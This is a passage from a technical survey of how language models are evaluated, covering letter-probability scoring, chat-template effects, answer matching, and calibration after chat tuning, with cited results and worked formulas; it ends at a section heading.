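For plain multiple-choice questions, the disagreement between a model's written answer and its most probable letter may be largely gone in newer models. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen3 chat models on reading questions that ended with an instruction to answer with exactly one of the four letters. Whenever the model's text contained an identifiable answer, that answer matched the most probable letter.

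The problem recurred when the prompt contained two tasks. Guo and colleagues showed a model a short note about a passage, then quoted a multiple-choice question on the passage, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked how many of 100 readers with only that note would answer correctly, allowing forecasts of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. Qwen3-4B usually answered the quoted question before giving its forecast. In one test, its most probable first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 cases. The scoring code considered only the five numbers, so it returned a forecast even in those cases.

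Averaged over the three models, these forecasts were no better than random. Their average AUC, the chance that a case where the reader was right gets a higher forecast than a case where the reader was wrong, was 0.493, compared with 0.5 for random forecasts. Supplying the start of the response, "Out of 100 such readers, about", raised it to 0.615. The same prefilling technique improved the base models' mathematics. Removing the instruction from the quoted question also stopped the models from starting their responses with a letter.

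Guo and colleagues propose a check that needs no correct answers. For a prompt $c$, they add up the probability of all the tokens that could begin a permitted answer:

$$\mu(c)=\sum_{t\in T}p(t\mid c)$$

Here $T$ is the set of distinct first tokens of the permitted answers. This *option mass* is only 0.01 in the invented example with "Sure". A median option mass below 0.5 is treated as a warning sign. For Qwen3-4B's forecasts, the median was about $10^{-15}$, so anyone who recorded it would have noticed the problem.

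A score can still be useful when the option mass is low. The program lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence in an answer by prompting it to say whether the answer is true and reading the probability of the word "True". The Qwen3 models nearly always started with a letter instead, and on MMLU the program's score was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. But comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, even though both words were extremely improbable. A low option mass is therefore a reason to check the score against known answers, or at least to read some of the text.

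Similar scoring is common in other test software. AlpacaEval, which uses one model to compare the responses of others, reads probabilities over a fixed set of answers in 12 of its 44 configurations. In OpenCompass, a general test suite, 27 of the 131 configurations that use a model as grader quote a lettered question and then take the grader's first "A" or "B" as its verdict. Each of these configurations has the features that led to the failure Guo and colleagues found, though their work did not show that all of them fail.

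Probability scoring is impossible with many commercial models. When *MORABLES* (2025) tested models on the morals of fables, OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and the interfaces for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 returned none. A comparison of all these models therefore had to read answers from text for at least some of them. Probabilities would be of limited use for a reasoning model anyway, because its first token normally begins the reasoning.

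### Six models with and without a chat template

A tester who uses text scoring still has to decide on the chat template, the system message and the placement of any solved examples, all of which can change the score. Even the template a chat model was trained on doesn't always give it the best score.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, compared the two formats while preparing an experiment on skipping and repeating a model's layers. They gave six chat models the same 200 mathematics questions with and without the template. The prompt asked for only the final answer, in a box, and included one solved example, "What is 1+1?" Responses could be at most 50 tokens long.

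| Chat model | Accuracy without template | Accuracy with template | Fewer right out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 78 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 36 |

Accuracy fell for all six models, though by only one question for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-32B tends to reason before it answers and often reached the 50-token limit before it finished, so it's very unlikely that the template took away its ability to do mathematics. Even without the template, raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased its accuracy on the hardest questions from 5.6% to 37.0%. The template probably made the model more likely to write out an explanation, although Westerhoff and colleagues didn't test the template with a longer limit.

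Their separate comparison of six prompts, on 10,000 questions, shows that scores depend heavily on what goes inside the template. Qwen3-32B scored 51.4% when the template presented the solved example as an earlier exchange, with the question in a user turn and the boxed answer in an assistant turn, compared with 34.8% for the best prompt without a template. In the smaller test, where the template had reduced its score to 1.0%, the example and the new question were in a single user turn. The wording and the answer-checking code also differed between these prompts, so the layout may not explain the whole difference. Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with the example in separate turns (30.0%) than without a template (33.7%).

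Prefilling gives cleaner evidence, because the user's message stayed the same. With a template and no solved example, Qwen3-8B scored 5.1%, and 91.2% of its responses contained no boxed answer. When the researchers wrote the start of the response, every response had a box and accuracy rose to 31.6%. Qwen3-8B failed differently when the prompt had neither a template nor an example. The instructions were to format the answer as a box containing the word "ANSWER", and the model copied that word in 43.8% of cases.

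System messages make such comparisons harder to interpret. Westerhoff and colleagues added a system message along with the template for three of the six models, so either could have caused the drop. Lambert explains that developers use these messages to supply context, such as today's date, or to correct unwanted behaviour. Two tests can therefore both use a model's own template and still give it different instructions.

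Other tasks give the opposite result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tests chat models on screening job applications. Using the chat template raised the validity score from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Gemma-2-2B. Both models remained unreliable, however. With the template, Gemma's decisions flipped more often when a résumé's presentation changed (0.456, up from 0.363), while Llama's flipped somewhat less often.

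The template also affects tests in which the model writes nothing. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) measured how often Qwen2.5 models gave the better of two responses a higher probability per token, across 5,120 pairs. At every model size, the tuned version beat the base version with or without the template. Comparisons across sizes were less stable. The tuned 3-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter base model were almost level without the template, at 72.3% and 72.6%, but with it the tuned model led 77.2% to 73.2%. Leaving out the template can therefore hide a difference between two models. With the template, the average gap in log-probability between better and worse responses also roughly doubled for the two larger tuned models, so researchers who use the size of that gap need to be more careful than those who only count which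 response wins.

### What the test software does

Many of these choices are built into lm-evaluation-harness, a free program for running standard benchmarks. It offers plain-text and chat versions of tests such as MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025), who were tuning chat models for financial work, call its chat version "at best, outdated".

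They have two main objections. First, the user's turn ends with "Answer: Let's think step by step", a phrase that is meant to start the model's own text and that no real user would write there. Second, Qwen3 models are trained to reason inside a marked section before they answer, but the program's format leaves that section empty and already closed, so any reasoning has to come after it. Caillaut and colleagues rewrote all their tests so that the user's turn contains only the question and its options, the system message states the answer format, and the reasoning goes inside the marked section.

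The format usually made little difference to the models' scores, but on the programming tasks in HumanEval, Qwen3 32B scored 0.37 with plain-text prompts and 0.88 with the rewritten chat format. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.66 to 0.78. Plain text can therefore badly underrate a chat model, though these results don't measure how much the program's own chat format lowers scores.

Some templates leave out the space or line break before the assistant's response, which can also affect results. In the forecasting experiment by Guo and colleagues, a Mistral model started with an unwanted answer letter in 46.9% of cases, and adding a space reduced this to 1.6%. In 2% to 4% of their reading questions, the chosen option changed depending on whether the test code looked up "A" or "A" with a space before it. They advise looking at the options' tokens within the full prompt, because two options can begin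 with the same token. The program lets testers supply the start of a response, which makes prefilling easy. To reproduce a score, someone else would need the template, the system message, the number and layout of the examples, any prefilled text and the length limit, as well as the names of the program and the benchmark.

### Taking the better of two scores

In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) compared their French and English chat models with many others. Some of the tests in lm-evaluation-harness had no chat version, so they wrote their own. Some chat models also did better on certain tests without a template, so the researchers ran each model on each test in both formats and reported the higher score.

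This makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model can do. A low score may only mean that the format was unsuitable, as with the 0.37 on HumanEval, but a high score is hard to get without the ability. Every model also gets the same two attempts, so a tester's choice of format doesn't favour any of them.

Picking the higher score does introduce an upward bias. Suppose both formats suit a model equally well, and each score has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the errors have correlation $\rho$ and follow a bell curve, the higher score is too high on average by

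$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

where $\pi$ is the ordinary constant 3.14. HumanEval has 164 tasks, so at 40% accuracy $\sigma$ is about 3.8 points, and with a correlation of 0.5 the bias is about 1.5 points. On a test with thousands of questions it is only a few tenths of a point. This matters when two small models are close together, but it is minor compared with the 51 points that Qwen3 32B gained from chat format.

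A bigger drawback is that the higher score may come from a setup nobody uses, since people who talk to a chat model always go through its template. If the model scores 40% without the template and 1% with it, the 40% is evidence of ability, but a product with the same prompt and length limit would still fail. A table that uses the plain-text score for one test and the chat score for the next doesn't describe any single way of running the model.

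A second attempt doesn't help either if both formats are wrong. In Godey and colleagues' tables, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters scored 33%, 34% and 35% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, while their MMLU scores rose from 60% to 82%. Gemma 27B scored 84% on IFEval. We would expect a model nearly 20 times larger to be better at following instructions, so a problem with the format seems more likely, perhaps one involving the marked section for reasoning.

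The tester has already run both tests, so reporting both scores would take no extra work. Readers could then use the higher score to judge the model's ability and the score with the chat template to judge its behaviour in chat. A large gap between the scores would show that something is wrong with one of the formats.

### Asking the question without options

Many of these difficulties exist only because the model has to choose a letter. Researchers adopted multiple choice because free-form answers were expensive to grade, but language models can now grade them cheaply. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue for removing the options.

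They first showed that the options alone contain clues to the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and these seem to have made the right ones easier to recognise. The 41% doesn't measure how much of a chat model's score comes from such clues. Without fine-tuning, the same small model got only 23% from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may not use the clues.

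In *answer matching*, the tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model then compares that answer with the reference. This is an easier job than deciding from scratch whether an answer is right. To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used difficult problems from MATH, whose written answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's pi, which corrects for agreement by chance:

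$$\text{Scott's pi}=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the share of cases in which the two verdicts agree, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, 63% agreement gives 0.26 and 98.5% agreement gives 0.97.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against a reference answer | 0.97 |
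| DeepSeek-V3 matching against a reference answer | 0.98 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring gave the wrong result, the model chose the right option but got the problem wrong when it had to produce the answer. The researchers also graded free answers by hand on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Recent models used to match free answers to the reference answers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Some models ranked differently when they had to answer freely. Running a benchmark with free answers cost no more than running it as multiple choice.

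Current commercial chatbots also score higher when they are given answer options. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put the same questions about recent news to six models with and without options. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with five options and 70.2% or 71.1% without, depending on the grader. Random guessing explains only part of the gap. If the models knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they would score about 77% with options. The other ten points must come from recognising or eliminating options, or from free answers that the graders wrongly rejected.

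Many existing multiple-choice questions can't be converted to free-form ones. For example, *Which of the following is true?* has no answer without a list of options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) kept 62.8% of its questions after filtering, and some of those still needed their options, such as a legal question whose possible answers each combined a choice between state and federal law with a reason. A free-form benchmark made from the remaining questions therefore covers somewhat different material, and comparisons with the original score should use only the questions that appear in both.

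Free answers can also be partly right. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) used a model to grade free answers to questions about videos on a scale from 0 to 100. On the typical version of a benchmark, about 80% of the grades were neither 0 nor 100, so accuracy depended on the grade required for an answer to count as correct. Raising that threshold made the advantage of multiple choice appear larger. The reference answers were the correct options without their letters, and a model could lose credit for describing the right event in other words.

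## How chat tuning and chat format change a model's confidence

The probabilities that researchers use to pick a model's answer also measure its confidence. A confidence of 0.8 is reliable if about 80% of the answers with that confidence are right. Chat tuning can make a model's confidence much less reliable even when its accuracy stays the same or improves. This would count against the claim that the old measurement methods still work.

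### Measuring calibration

The most common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. The table works through 20 invented predictions that fall into three bins.

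| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The ECE is 0.16, or 16 percentage points, and most of it comes from the top bin. However, a model that gave all 20 answers a confidence of 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, since 13 of the 20 are right, but its confidence would not help identify the seven mistakes.

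For this reason, many studies also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model gets its best possible Brier score only by giving the true probabilities. AUC here is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example it is 0.58, not far above chance. AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a model can have a good AUC and still be far too confident.

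ECE values from different studies are hard to compare. Some researchers count only the model's chosen answer and others count every option, and the choice of bins also affects the result.

### Thresholds and hard cases

Someone who uses a model to classify text rarely needs to trust all its answers equally. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts on confident decisions and passes the rest to a larger model or a person. A system can also abstain from answering when its confidence is below a threshold.

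Suppose a system accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 and sends the rest to a person for review. In the invented example, it would accept ten answers. If the model were well calibrated, we would expect about 0.5 mistakes among them on average, but there are three, and nobody would review them.

With enough labelled cases, the operator could measure accuracy at each level of confidence and set the threshold accordingly. Poor calibration would then matter much less, although the threshold might stop working when the texts change. The threshold would also be fragile if nearly every answer had a confidence close to 1, because it might have to separate 0.999 from 0.9999.

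### Evidence from 2022 and 2023

In 2023, OpenAI plotted GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU before and after chat tuning. It grouped the model's probabilities for all four answer letters into bins and checked how often the letters in each bin were right. The base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the chat model was clearly less well calibrated. GPT-4's average exam score barely changed between the two versions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this effect.

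Researchers at Anthropic had seen something similar a year earlier, but they also found an easy repair. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. After RLHF, the models seemed very badly calibrated. The researchers then adjusted the *temperature* $T$, which rescales the probabilities of the options:

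$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and a temperature of 2.5, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76, and 0.99 becomes 0.86. The options stay in the same order, so the model's choices and accuracy don't change. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three tests. RLHF had therefore made the probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way but kept most of the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that a temperature can't correct.

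Base models were not always well calibrated either. Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" made even the largest one tested, with 52 billion parameters, less accurate and less well calibrated.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated which stage of chat tuning worsens calibration. They started from LLaMA-7B, an early base model from Meta, and tested calibration on predicting the next word, predicting names in Wikipedia text and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, increasingly so as they repeated the training data. Calibration worsened more with Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model had generated from 175 examples, than with more varied data from volunteers. Adding RLHF did little further harm.

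Two choices by Zhu and colleagues weaken their RLHF result. They started from the model that Alpaca had already damaged, and to save computing power they used LoRA, which trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA had limited the damage to calibration in their instruction-tuning experiments, so full RLHF might have damaged it more.

### Why next-token training should calibrate answers

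Letter probabilities work as a measure of confidence only when the answer is a single letter. The same answer to an open question can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group had the correct answer. They use the term *semantic calibration* for how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

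Nobody trains a base model to have this property, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it follows from the loss used in pretraining. Suppose that on a certain set of questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right for 60% of the questions. If $q$ is the probability of the most common answer, the part of the loss (cross-entropy) that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q)$$

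The loss is 0.696 at $q=0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q=0.6$. The model could therefore reduce its loss by making every wording of its top answer slightly less likely. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

The theory next assumes, plausibly, that pretraining will find any improvement that is easy to learn, because it runs for a long time with the aim of reducing this loss. But to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to adjust its first token, which requires some internal estimate of which answer the response will give. The theory therefore predicts good calibration only when the model can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

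Chain of thought usually breaks this condition, because on a hard mathematics problem the final answer depends on reasoning that the model has not yet written. Reinforcement learning removes the first step of the argument, since its objective is different. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model must choose between an answer that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time. If it gives the better answer with probability $q$, its average reward is

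$$0.6q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.2q$$

The reward is highest at $q=1$, so training pushes the model towards certainty even though it will be wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty, where developers still use one, would weaken this effect somewhat.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of mathematics and factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, whatever their size, while chat models were often overconfident. Base models that used chain of thought on mathematics were also badly calibrated, but underconfident. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when they gave it in well under 100% of their responses.

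The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B from the same line of training: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version trained further with DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the other two were better. This fits the theory, because instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and DPO does not.

Zhu and colleagues blamed instruction tuning and largely cleared RLHF, which seems to conflict with the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues. Differences in training could explain much of this conflict. Repeated training on the narrow Alpaca data may make a model certain about patterns that don't carry over to other text, and the theory predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data. Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration using the probabilities of single tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues used the meaning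 of whole responses. It is therefore safer to conclude that either stage can harm calibration than that one is generally to blame.

Other explanations are specific to preference training. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are right, which would teach a chat model to express more confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead attribute poor calibration to *preference collapse*. If 70% of people prefer one response to another, training may lead the model to favour it almost every time. They argue that this tendency carries over to choosing among lettered options.

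### Confidence after reasoning

Yaldiz and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on two classification tasks. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 examples per task and used the probability of the final label as the confidence. The table shows averages over the three models for content moderation, where the model decides whether a prompt is safe.

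| Training | Accuracy | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 79.4% | 20.6% | 19.3 points |
| Supervised | 86.5% | 13.5% | 4.2 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 11.5% | 11.3 points |

A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an expected calibration error (ECE) equal to its error rate. The original models and those trained by reinforcement learning have an ECE very close to their error rate, so reinforcement learning lowered ECE almost entirely by reducing mistakes. Only supervised training made a model's confidence informative about whether its answer was correct.

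The reasoning before the label seems to be the cause. Once a model has written several sentences arguing for "unsafe", the label only repeats the conclusion, and its probability is close to 1 however doubtful the argument was. Reinforcement learning can't fix this by rewarding less confident responses, because the model almost never produces any.

The training method and the use of reasoning also changed together in this comparison, because the supervised models gave a label immediately while the models trained by reinforcement learning reasoned first. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) provides a closer comparison, applying both kinds of training to Qwen3-4B-Instruct with the same data. The supervised training included written reasoning for two of the seven tasks. Average ECE was 0.034 after supervised training and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, so reasoning alone is less likely to explain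 the difference. On mathematics, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made already overconfident models more overconfident.

### Tuned weights or chat format

Most earlier comparisons tested the base model with plain text and the chat model with its template, so the weights and the format changed together. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two by also testing the chat model without its template. They tested six pairs of base and chat models on MMLU and calculated ECE from the probabilities of all four answer letters. In chat format, they started the assistant's turn with "Answer:", which should avoid most of the mismatch between the first token and the written answer.

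| Model | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, the new weights account for 83% of the increase in ECE and the template for the rest. So chat models are badly calibrated even when they receive the same plain text as a base model. The template's share differs between families. It accounts for about half of the increase in both Llama models and almost none of it in Qwen3 4B. While ECE increased, accuracy also rose, from 68.1% for the base models to 72.9% for the chat models with a template.

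In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about confident mistakes. They gave models 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. They also conclude that the weights are mainly responsible, but their counts support this less clearly.

| Model | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, with template | Share of the increase due to the template |
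|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 85% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 66% |

For Llama and Qwen, the template adds more mistakes than the new weights do. In relative terms, the two effects are equal for Llama, whose count rises sixfold with the new weights and sixfold again with the template, while the weights have the larger effect for the other two models. Neither way of dividing the increase is clearly right. The exact counts are also uncertain, because Qwen3 8B made 50 confident mistakes before tuning and 1,768 after in the paper's main comparison, but 92 and 924 in this experiment.

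The way Huang and colleagues measured confidence may exaggerate the template's share. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response:

$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

Suppose a chat model writes a 15-token sentence in which the answer is a single token with probability 0.5 and every other token is nearly certain. Then $\bar p$ is $0.5^{1/15}$, or about 0.955, so a wrong answer would count as a confident mistake even though the model gave it a probability of only 0.5. If the template leads to longer responses, it could raise the number of confident mistakes this way without changing the model's confidence about the fact.

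That can't be the whole explanation, though. Huang and colleagues sampled ten more responses to each question that a model had confidently answered wrong, and in 68.4% of cases the chat models kept giving the same wrong answer. Variation between sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51, close to random, for chat models. Instruction tuning and preference training both contributed in the Llama models they followed through successive stages of tuning.

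### The same answer in the assistant's turn and the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that a chat model would be more confident in an answer that seemed to be its own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each MMLU question, so an "own" answer here means any answer in the assistant's turn, even one the model would never have chosen.

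They measured confidence in three ways. The first, which Kadavath and colleagues had called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "true" when it judges the answer. The other two asked the model for a percentage or for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". The table gives the average ECE for the six model pairs. The last column shows how much more confident the chat models were in an answer when it was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's.

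| Way of asking | Base model | Chat model, assistant's turn | Chat model, user's turn | Extra confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.288 | 0.190 | 15.8 points |
| Percentage | 0.393 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 18.1 points |
| Phrase | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.240 | 26.8 points |

Confidence in an answer was higher when it appeared in the assistant's turn, for every model and every way of asking. On average, the difference was smaller but still present for mathematics problems, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, though it almost vanished for Qwen3 30B on GSM8K. For GPT-5.2, a commercial model, confidence was 7.6 to 22.2 points higher for answers in its own turn.

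A tendency to agree with users would have had the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest instead that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. In a related result, *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models changed their answers 7.1 points more often when a counterargument was labelled as their own earlier output. Kadavath and colleagues had noted that a language model normally has no explicit way to tell its own words from someone else's. The chat template provides one, and chat tuning encourages the model to treat the two differently.

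When the researchers asked for a percentage or a phrase, they wrote "your answer" for one turn and "the answer" for the other, so some of the effect may come from the wording rather than the turn. Calibration was also better in the user's turn partly because the models were less confident overall. Three of the four options are always wrong, so a model that gave every option 25% would have an ECE of zero. The chat models' confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% in the user's. A lower total improves ECE even if the model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC would measure that ability, but the researchers report only ECE, Brier scores and average confidence.

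### Remedies

Adjusting the temperature is still the easiest remedy for anyone who can read a model's probabilities and has some labelled examples. Xiao and colleagues compared it with further training on four models tuned with RLHF or DPO. Their *calibration-aware fine-tuning* trains the model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer letters. The table shows average ECE on questions from the same datasets and on a science test that they did not use for training.

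| Method | Same datasets | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.174 | 0.118 |
| Temperature | 0.080 | 0.076 |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 0.045 | 0.042 |

Adjusting the temperature removed about half of the error on familiar questions and a third on new ones. This is a smaller improvement than Kadavath and colleagues reported, but it supports their view that much of the problem is in how the probabilities are scaled. Fine-tuning did better on average and left the quality of open-ended responses about the same. However, it requires access to the weights, and both datasets were multiple-choice, so the result may not carry over to free answers.

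Adjusting the temperature also helps little when a label follows written reasoning, because almost every probability is close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues changed the reinforcement learning objective to adjust the label's probability directly, which reduced ECE by up to 9 points with about the same accuracy. Huang and colleagues modified DPO to limit how strongly it can favour one response over another, which produced up to 35.3% fewer confident mistakes than standard DPO. Their methods without retraining, such as asking the model to check itself, removed at most about 8% of confident mistakes while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

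Better calibration doesn't always make it easier to find a model's mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning models to state their confidence more accurately. On tasks unlike the training data, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy (ECE) fell from 46.9 to 25.5 points, but stated confidence also became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC fell from 65.7% to 61.2%).

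Any chat model can be asked to state its confidence, including commercial models that don't reveal probabilities. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. But in the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, with the answer in the assistant's turn, the average ECE was 0.608 for stated percentages and 0.220 for letter probabilities. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the letter probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, while a model can say it is 90% sure of each of the four options. Even so, an error that large makes stated percentages a poor basis for a threshold.

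Moving the model's answer to the user's turn is a simple way to improve calibration without training. The researchers put the question and the model's answer in a new user message and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. This lowered ECE by an average of 10 to 26 points, depending on how they asked. For P(True), ECE was still twice that of the base models, so the method only partly reverses the effect of chat tuning. It also requires an extra request for each answer.

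Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. So anyone who plans to rely on a model's confidence will usually have to test it on their own labelled cases.

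## Tasks split into planned questions, and answers challenged by the user

A conversation can change a model's answer even when the first message states the whole task. A researcher can plan questions that each cover one part of the task, or a user can challenge an answer by asking whether it is right. In early tests of ChatGPT and similar models, planned questions generally raised scores and challenges lowered them. If the added turns caused these changes, both results are evidence that a single complete prompt doesn't fairly represent how a model behaves in use.

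### Information extraction in two stages

Information extraction turns text into structured records, such as a list of people and their nationalities. Wei, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *ChatIE*, divided it into two stages. ChatGPT first received a sentence with a list of possible types of relation, name or event, and named the types that were present. It then answered one or more questions about each of these types, which the researchers generated from templates. For a relation $r$ between a subject $s$ and an object $o$ in a sentence $x$, the two stages correspond to the two factors in

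$$p(s,r,o\mid x)=p(r\mid x)\,p(s,o\mid x,r)$$

In one test sentence, Bono praises how Jacques Chirac, then president of France, argued for supporting Africa. ChatGPT returned an empty list when given 12 relations, four subject types and five object types in a single prompt and asked for every match. In the two-stage version, it first picked "person-nationality" from the 12 relations. When told in the next question that this relation links a person and a country, it answered with Jacques Chirac and France.

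The table shows F1 scores on six datasets, three of them in Chinese.

| Dataset | Task | One prompt | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuIE2.0 (Chinese) | Relations | 10.7 | 70.9 |
| NYT11-HRL | Relations | 7.4 | 37.5 |
| MSRA (Chinese) | Names | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| conllpp | Names | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| DuEE1.0 (Chinese) | Events | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| ACE05 | Events | 13.2 | 14.3 |

The average gain is 16.7 points, but the two relation datasets account for 90% of it. The average gain on the other four is 2.4 points.

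*GPTEval*, a survey by Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), says that the extra questions did not make ChatGPT outperform supervised systems. This is true of the best supervised systems on all six datasets, but ChatIE beat some weaker models trained on all the labelled data, narrowly on DuIE2.0 and by 25 points on DuEE1.0.

For names, a better single prompt or a newer model seems to help more than the second stage. *DE-NER* reports 70.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on CoNLL-2003 with an ordinary zero-shot prompt. ChatIE reached only 65.0 with the same model when Wei and colleagues repeated their test on conllpp, a corrected version of CoNLL-2003. Kim and Yoon report 81.8 for GPT-5 mini, which is higher than both.

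### Asking ChatGPT to revise its work

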